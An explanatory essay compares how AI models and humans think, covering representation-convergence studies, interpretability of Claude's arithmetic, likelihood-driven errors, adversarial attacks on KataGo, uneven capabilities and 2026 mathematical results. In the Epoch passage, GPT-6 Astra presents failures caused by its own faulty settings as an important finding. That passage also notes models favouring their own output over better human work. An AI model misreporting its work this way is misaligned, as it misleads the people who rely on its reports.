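Brains and computer chips are also made of different materials and probably learn by different methods. An animal keeps learning throughout its life, whereas a model normally begins each conversation with the same fixed weights. Karpathy thinks the pressures matter more than these differences, because the pressures determine what a system becomes in the long run.

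The comparison is useful for making predictions, but it is not evidence that models think differently. Different mechanisms can produce the results that a pressure favors, and different pressures can lead to similar mechanisms. Octopuses and vertebrates live very differently, yet they separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because there are only so many good ways to form an image. The number of good ways to represent the world may also be limited.

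Karpathy thinks the human material that models learn from blurs the contrast. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called language models "ghosts" rather than animals because they imitate what people have put on the internet. He added that developers could make them more animal-like over time.

### The case for convergence

Models may develop human-like inner workings partly because they have to predict what people write, which reflects people's beliefs, feelings and habits of reasoning. Some evidence also suggests that a model's assistant character reuses what the model has learned about human characters. A more surprising argument is that networks may become alike even when they learn from completely different material.

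*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Each network uses these numbers in its own way, so researchers can't compare them directly, but they can compare which items each network places close together. If two networks both place a photograph of a spaniel nearer to one of a poodle than to one of a bus, their representations match in that respect.

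Huh and colleagues first compared 78 networks that process images. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied much more. They then compared image networks with language models, giving the image networks only pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. For each picture and its caption, they found which other examples each network represented most similarly, and counted how many were the same for both networks. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its matches tended to overlap with those of the image networks.

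Huh and colleagues offer three explanations. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy more requirements than one that works for a few, so fewer representations qualify. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to contain it. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options further. Brains also have to extract structure from images and sounds, and Huh and colleagues cite earlier work that found similarities between networks and brain activity. The hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and captions are two kinds of shadow of the same world.

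Later tests have weakened the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity give large networks higher scores partly by chance. Large networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists look more similar by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons and two of 40 layers allow 1,600, so the larger pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. After they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the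 items were.

Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly rough. The original comparison used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated it with far larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With 1,024 pairs, an image network and a language model shared an average of 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.8%, or about one neighbour for every twelve items.

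In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be whatever other car is there, so both networks choose it. In a large one, the image network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable. The fall in agreement can't be entirely due to a harder test, because two language models, or two image networks, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

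Koepke and colleagues also checked whether language models' agreement with image networks has kept rising as the language models have improved. Across 55 language models, the trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability with tests close to text prediction, but it levelled off when they used tests of knowledge and reasoning. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

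In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity through the scalp, from six people watching a television series. The networks that captured more information from the recordings were more similar to one another. They also agreed more with language models in overall structure, but not consistently with image networks, and their nearest neighbours showed no consistent trend. This is mixed support at best, and six people is a small sample.

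*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing. A railway's table of fares may have almost the same pattern as its table of distances, but it represents prices, not distances. Even if two networks do share a representation, they may use it differently, just as two people can plan routes from the same map by different methods.

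### Predicting people without thinking like them

A more direct way to connect models with human thought is to train one on human behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed an experiment's structure or the story around it. They also found that the extra training brought the model's internal representations closer to human brain activity.

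Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads instead towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it, and notes that the developers' first draft made a stronger claim than the *Nature* paper. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental mechanisms.

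The critics are right that accurate prediction doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. A tide table compiled from decades of records can predict high water very accurately without any account of the moon's gravity. The comparison with brain activity is better evidence than the predictions, because it concerns what happens inside the model. But Gröger and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change which model looks most like a brain. Centaur's success shows that a language model can be trained to predict human choices, but not that ordinary models, which lack this training, already choose as people do.

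### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers can sometimes follow a calculation through a network instead of guessing it from the answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features influence others.

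One of their problems was 36 + 59. Instead of working column by column and carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do, Claude used two routes at the same time:

1. One route estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at a total of about 92.
2. The other dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
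3. Claude then combined the results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it accurately described the school method of carrying the 1, but this did not match what the network had done. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

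The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected places, such as references to scientific journals, where the year of publication depends on the volume number. The researchers used one of these references to check that the feature affected the output. Claude would normally have completed it with the year 1995, but when they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the network uses these features to work out final digits.

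This is strong evidence that part of the calculation differs from the written method taught in schools, but how far it differs from human thought is harder to establish. People also estimate, and most adults know from memory that 6 + 9 is 15. People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its research method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short prompts, and that its tools may introduce patterns that are not in the network.

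Other results in the same study look more familiar. When completing a rhyming couplet, Claude activated a feature for the final word, "rabbit", before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Replacing the Texas feature with one for California changed the answer to Sacramento. A person might well plan a rhyme or answer the question in the same way. The same model therefore seems to have learned some methods that resemble ours and others that do not.

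### Mistakes that depend on how likely the text is

A system's errors can also reveal how it works. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should stop testing language models as if they were human and instead ask what problem the models were trained to solve. They borrow this approach from biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later. It has a better memory for places than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds.

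For language models, the main problem was predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that this would leave models better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. One was the shift cipher, a code that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The results for GPT-4 included:

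| Task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy, likely or common | Accuracy, unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | How likely the correct answer is as English text | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How likely the correct answer is as English text | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Whether the version of the game is common or rare | 42% | 23% |
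| Encoding with a shift cipher | How likely the original sentence is | 21% | 11% |

The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 places is more than a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12, though a person decoding letter by letter would find 12 no harder than 13. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English that begins in a similar way, as we would expect from a system that relies heavily on what text usually looks like.

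Expectations affect people too. A proofreader can miss a misprint by seeing the word that should be there. A careful person can largely avoid this by following the procedure, but GPT-4 often couldn't.

Models that reason before answering do much better at such tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, an unusual task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

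Although o1-preview was almost perfect at both kinds of acronym, it generated far more text before answering the unusual kind, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using words that all began with "i", the model was also better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The results are still valuable because McCoy and colleagues predicted the direction of the errors from the training before they ran the tests. The follow-up suggests that later training adds new methods without completely removing the effects of earlier training. To avoid the problem, McCoy and colleagues also suggested letting a model run ordinary computer code for steps where probability should play no part.

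### Learning something new

Familiar tasks are a weak basis for comparing people and models, because a model may have seen thousands of similar examples. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, avoided this by teaching people and models the same invented facts. They ranked five famous Americans, including Albert Einstein and Elvis Presley, by imaginary skill at chess. The learners practised true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test then reversed the names or paired people further apart in the ranking. Someone who has learned that Lincoln is better than Einstein and Einstein better than Roosevelt should be able to work out that Roosevelt is worse than Lincoln.

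The researchers trained three open models by adjusting their weights, and recruited 72 people. They analysed the 54 people who had learned the original statements well enough. The models had learned those statements perfectly, but did worse on the test:

| Ranking | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein above Presley, as most would expect | 90% | 79% |
| Presley above Einstein | 86% | 73% |

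When the test reversed the names, the models did no better than guessing. They had learned that one person was better than another without learning, in any usable form, that the second was worse than the first.

The models did better when they could reread all the practice statements during the test, though still not as well as people. When the researchers gave one model the ranking as a list, it answered almost perfectly. It could evidently do the reasoning, but it had not organised the facts into a ranking on its own. Many of the people had done so, and those who said they kept a ranking in mind scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others. Excluding people who failed to learn the statements probably raised the human average somewhat. Newer models or other ways of training them might also do better.

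Bazigaran and Sohn's *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* found another difference using the "number game", in which players see examples from a hidden set of numbers and judge what else belongs to it. A player who sees 16 might apply a rule and guess powers of two, or go by similarity and guess numbers close to 16. People moved flexibly between rules and similarity, while the language models relied more on mathematical rules. People could also generalise from a single example, whereas the models needed more.

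### Superhuman players with strange weaknesses

Not all these differences are signs that models are inferior. Computer programs, for example, have been better than any human at the board game Go for years. In 2022 and 2023, a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo was superhuman, even though it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could defeat it.

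Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. People can easily see the threat, and some learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

In 2024 researchers tried to remove the weakness by training the program on positions of this kind, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all of them, mostly with variations on the same trick.

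A human player who overlooked such an obvious threat would almost certainly be a beginner, but KataGo could overlook it and still defeat a professional in a normal game. The blunder shows that KataGo judges positions differently from people, but not how well it plays the rest of the time. Similarly, Claude got the sum right without using the school method. The fact that a system does something differently from people is therefore poor evidence that it can't do it well. Finding out requires testing the system on the range of cases that matter, including unusual ones.

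Identical results also don't show that two systems use the same method. Both the school method and Claude's method give 95 for 36 + 59, so correct answers alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers detected the differences in this section by choosing cases where two methods would give different results, such as a rare cipher or a reversed sentence, or by changing something inside the network. Asking the model is not a reliable alternative, since Claude explained its arithmetic by describing the school method, which it had not used.

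## Strength in mathematics and science without matching ability elsewhere

By the 1980s computers could play strong draughts and solve problems from intelligence tests, but no robot could cross a cluttered room as reliably as a toddler. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this mismatch in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and researchers now call it Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution explains it. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice how much work they involve. Abstract reasoning is far more recent and people find it difficult, but a computer may need much less processing for it than for catching a ball.

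This explanation fits current AI less well than it fitted the machines of the 1980s. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) notes that AI has steadily matched or overtaken people at recognising faces, producing language and working out what others are thinking, and evolution shaped those skills too. Moravec's more general lesson, that the tasks people find hardest may not be the hardest for machines, still holds.

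### The claim and an argument against it

A modern version of the paradox is the claim that an AI system could surpass people at mathematical and scientific analysis while falling short of them at much else. The claim is about what is possible, so a single real example would establish it. The system could still be useful outside mathematics, and its gaps could later close. "Falling short" has to mean doing worse than a competent person in the relevant line of work, since nearly everyone does worse than the best specialist.

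The main argument against the claim starts from what we know about people:

1. People who are very good at mathematics are usually competent at most other things.
2. This is because hard mathematics requires general abilities, such as planning, learning from mistakes and keeping track of a long chain of reasoning.
3. An AI that does equally hard mathematics must have the same general abilities.
4. It will therefore be competent at most other things too.

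The starting observation is broadly true, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But the explanation for it is weak because it leaves out human biology and schooling. Before a mathematician proves her first theorem, she has learned to walk, talk, cross a road and get on with other children, and has sat through years of lessons in other subjects. Her health and nutrition as a child affected her whole brain, including the parts she doesn't use for mathematics. Much of her general competence therefore comes from growing up human, and she would have had it even if she had become a plumber. A language model learns mathematics without any of this, so its mathematical ability is much weaker evidence than a person's that it can do other things.

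The argument still has some merit. A long proof requires planning and noticing when an approach is failing, and a model that learns these skills in mathematics may be able to use them elsewhere. How well these skills transfer is an empirical question.

### The mathematical results of 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Williams says this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

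In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations describing the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result.

In October OpenAI released a large batch of results, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". Williams puts the number of significant results at 706. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that there were 377 and that most came from a single prompt. People seem to have contributed little to most of these solutions beyond posing the question.

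Proving the Riemann hypothesis took much more human help. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months, repeatedly using his expert knowledge to guide the work. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he steered the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He didn't publish an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

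People also contributed less directly to all these results, by posing the problems, in one case 167 years earlier, and by writing the mathematics that the models learned from. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The results are still just as impressive, because human mathematicians also depend on their predecessors, and many of them had the same problems and literature.

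The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. The proof alone is an imperfect example because Alpöge and an AI produced it together. The October results are better evidence of what models can do without an expert's guidance. Yates's judgement looks reasonable for solving problems that someone has already stated precisely, but whether the proofs contain new ideas is a separate question.

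All these results are theorems, including the one about fluids, which required no measurements of a real liquid. They are strong evidence for the claim about mathematics, but much weaker evidence for the claim about science where it depends on designing experiments and interpreting the results.

### How similar models perform at other work

In October, the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models attempted 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

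Epoch's staff then graded the work by the standards they apply to one another. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements on a detailed list, and Epoch would be happy to hand over the task only if the work scored 100%. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any of the tasks.

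The table compares the leading models' results with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Test | Capabilities index | Average score on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

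Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2's index score was a record. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it on the index but was 17 points behind on Epoch's work tasks. Equal benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee that two models will be equally useful in an office, even though benchmark scores tend to rise together.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer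 made a simple one.

In the November test, models working on research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. These weaknesses matter for the claim about science because a researcher who mistakes an equipment fault for a discovery will reach false conclusions, however good her mathematics and data analysis are.

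The models did better on some tasks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor. Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

Epoch's test comes from a single organisation, and its standard is demanding. It measures whether a model can do the job unsupervised, which is harder than helping with it. Many new employees would also fail to produce finished work at the first attempt without asking anyone a question. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they missed may be the difficult ones.

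Other tests of professional work give broadly similar results. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and that the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The newest models do substantially better than earlier ones.

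In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result and thought it would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model could correct each fault within minutes once it was pointed out, but hadn't identified any of them itself. Mollick thinks the remaining weaknesses are now mostly in taste and judgement, where it is hard to tell whether the model has failed or the user has asked for the wrong thing.

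ARC-AGI-3 comes from a series of tests designed around problems that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9%, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, found that it used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That score required a particularly powerful harness, meaning the software and tools through which a model works. Fortune (2026) reported that the model scored 63% with the standard harness, still well ahead of any other publicly available model in September.

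These results are evidence against the idea that models succeed only at the kinds of problem they were trained on. They also make it harder to say what "the system" can do, because the same model was close to perfect or far from it depending on its tools.

### General but uneven

Some AI programs are brilliant within one subject and useless outside it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, solved geometry problems from mathematical olympiads in 2024 and could do nothing else. If a program of this kind had proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would have learned very little from the proof about the future of office work, just as we learned very little about it from Deep Blue's victory at chess.

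The models behind the results of 2026, by contrast, can also do work outside mathematics. According to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Alpöge used an unreleased version of the Claude chatbot. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI also sells it as an office assistant that can fill in forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and build a website.

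The evidence therefore supports describing these systems as general but uneven rather than narrow. The argument from human mathematicians is partly right. Strength in mathematics has come with a wide range of other abilities, probably because both depend on the same pretraining and on skills such as planning. But the argument also implies that those abilities will be about as strong as a gifted mathematician's, and they often aren't. For example, few people who could help prove a famous theorem would report their own faulty settings as a discovery.

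Epoch tested models such as Fable 5.2, but not the unreleased model Alpöge used, which might be better at everything else too. Still, Epoch's results show that unevenness is common among closely related models, so it would be surprising if the unreleased one had none.

A model's abilities can also be uneven within technical work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematical version of Epoch's index but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law, but judged it bad at software engineering.

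### Why mathematics leads

The most important reason for the models' strength in mathematics is that a computer can check the answers. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, because no person could have read all 17 million lines in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless certified it the day after its release. The volunteers had to confirm four things:

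- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that exact statement and not an easier one that looks similar. Two independent comparison tools agreed that it does.
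- Each step follows from the rules of logic. Several checking programs in different programming languages confirmed this, and two of them come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

Computers could do everything except choose the wording of the hypothesis, which required human judgement about meaning. People had settled that wording before Alpöge's proof existed.

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can mark thousands of attempts at a problem. Nobody can mark thousands of business strategies this way, because it might take years to find out which ones worked.

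Checking also helps after training. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The checker discards the failures, so the model can solve the problem almost every time even though nearly all its attempts are wrong. Without a checker, the user would have about five correct proofs among 500 and no easy way to find them.

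An agent's best performance matters most when one success is enough, but running a project is more like the opposite case, where one failure can ruin everything and the agent's worst performance matters most. Coey points out that the agent has to succeed at every step in a sequence, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. With 20 steps at 99% each, it succeeds about 82% of the time. If it is only 50% reliable at one of them, perhaps because that step requires judging what a client wants, its overall success rate falls to about 41%.

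Ease of checking doesn't fully explain this pattern. Programming is also easy to check, at least in part, yet the leading model in mathematics did not lead in software engineering. A good test makes it possible to train a model intensively, but a company still has to decide to do so, and software can pass its tests without being good. It is also harder to say in advance exactly what software should do than what a mathematician should prove, because clients often discover what they want halfway through.

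### Whether the unevenness will last

Before the proofs of 2026, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, expected jaggedness to continue. One of several reasons she gave in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* was that some work is easy to check and some isn't. Her examples of work that isn't easy to check included planning a child's summer around camps, friends and reviews, which isn't intellectually demanding but has no obvious score.

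Toner also argued that some work depends on information that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste in all the code for a program, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to use several awkward university websites, work with guidance that may be out of date, and know which person to call when something goes wrong. Even if someone built a system that could do this at Georgetown, it might not work at another university.

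Another reason was that AI faces opponents in some settings. A scientist who uses AI for research doesn't have to worry about someone trying to trick it, but a company that lets an agent deal with the public does, and so does an army. Toner's last reason was physical work, which she thinks is part of many jobs that look purely mental. Her husband is a chemist whose experiments involve building parts, finding out why they don't fit, and in one case taping a takeaway container to the apparatus. A senior scientist could advise him by video call, but only because that scientist has spent decades in laboratories.

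Mathematics is favourable to AI in all of these respects. Its answers can be checked, most of the background knowledge it requires is written down, no one is working against the solver, and it needs no laboratory. Toner's reasons therefore explain the pattern of 2026 fairly well, although she gave them to explain the weaknesses of older models. She noted, for example, that models able to answer doctoral-level science questions couldn't count how many times two lines crossed.

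The simplest argument that the gaps will close is that larger and better-trained models improve at everything. Toner's example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which compares successive models with a preschooler, a primary school pupil and a bright secondary school pupil, and then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The comparison depends on models developing as children do, which is the point in dispute. But many weaknesses have disappeared quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest level, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

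Tools can also close gaps in ability. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and a better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 63% to 99.9%. Tools help most when someone knows the weakness and can build a tool for it. It is less clear what tool would have detected that Fable 5.2's literature course was dull.

The boldest argument is that AI will learn to repair its own weaknesses, perhaps by automating AI research. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that tests a modest version of this idea. An agent receives one of 21 tasks and $10, $50 or $200 for data and computing power, and has to produce a model that does the task well. Stronger agents reliably did better with more money. In 28% of attempts, agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a model from scratch.

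Inventing a better training method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could find an improvement as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models hadn't seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of its gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result is from October 2026, and the tested models already have successors, so the gap is no reason to think that AI research will stay out of reach.

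Most of the evidence that gaps are closing comes from tasks with a clear score, including games and the FrontierML tasks. This fits both Toner's view and her opponents', who disagree about how much other work can be scored. Epoch's list of requirements for a good chart or research plan is a step toward scoring such work, since a developer could train a model to satisfy similar lists. But the model might learn to score well without doing better work. The rise from 65% to 82% between Epoch's two tests suggests that models can improve quickly even at fairly open-ended work, although two tests a few weeks apart don't establish a trend.

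Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive before then, even if its abilities remain uneven. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal, because it determines who gains power and who can respond.

Coey also argues against judging progress by what AI still does badly, because if a system's abilities are very uneven, most will be far above human level by the time the weakest reaches it. He doubts that science will be among the last areas where AI matches humans. In his example, an AI that knew only what physicists knew in 1904 might reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 and still be worse than the best human at selling software to companies.

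## Whether analytical skill amounts to innovation

Many people who accept that AI can prove difficult theorems still doubt that it can innovate. Analysis means answering a question using the information and methods available. Innovation means producing something new and valuable, such as a concept, method or question that other people go on to use. The two overlap, because a difficult proof nearly always includes a step that nobody had thought of before. The disagreement is about how much novelty AI systems can produce, and what kind.

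### Four abilities and three kinds of creativity

The history of prime numbers shows that a discovery can draw on many abilities. Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and noticed that they thin out in a regular way. There are roughly x/ln x primes up to a large number x, where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. This raised the question of whether the pattern continues for ever. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested studying the points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin used his approach to prove Gauss's pattern in 1896.

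Riemann also guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, now called the critical line. This guess is the Riemann hypothesis. He made a few brief attempts to prove it, then put it aside because he didn't need it for his work. Other mathematicians only gradually realised how much depended on it.

The four abilities in this story are solving a problem someone has posed, choosing a method, posing a good question, and recognising which questions and results matter. Different people supplied them at different times, so an AI that has one may not have the others.

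The philosopher Margaret Boden classified new ideas by how they relate to existing ones. Her 1990 book *The Creative Mind* distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Descartes did when he described geometric shapes with algebra.
- Exploratory creativity finds something unexpected within an accepted framework. Yates compares the Riemann proof to "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it was brilliant, and it followed the ordinary rules of Go.
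- Transformational creativity changes the framework. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that other geometries were possible.

The boundaries are blurred, since Descartes's combination also changed how people did geometry. Some combinations have been worth more than most new frameworks, so combination is not the inferior kind.

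### Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, doubted that current tools could lead to genuine artificial general intelligence. He thought that they were instead making "artificial general cleverness" a reality, meaning the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. A clever system may rely on chance, brute force or tricks similar to ones in its training data. It may often be wrong, but strict checking can still make it very useful. Tao compared the result to a magic trick that loses some of its wonder once we know how it works. He wrote that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people but much less so in AI tools.

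In the March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Tao, a mathematician, for an example of intelligence that isn't just cleverness. Tao described two mathematicians working on a problem that neither can solve. One suggests a strategy, it fails, they change it, and they gradually map out what works. He said AI systems were like robots that could jump higher than any person but couldn't grab a ledge partway up and jump again from there.

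Tao's definition depends on how a system gets its results, so an impressive result alone can't show that the system is more than clever. This is reasonable but hard to apply, because people also use ad hoc means. Tao says that mathematicians usually start on a new problem by trying the standard techniques one at a time. He estimates that existing methods typically take a paper in a top journal 80% of the way, and that the rest requires a new technique. The more useful question is whether AI can supply that remaining 20%.

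Tao also told Patel that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure that proving it would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. He said this eight months before the proof appeared, so he can't have chosen the standard to belittle the result.

### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

Experts have been able to study two earlier results more closely than the proof of the full hypothesis. In October OpenAI's models proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version in which the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur but need not all lie on the critical line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn,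 who helped develop some of its techniques, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

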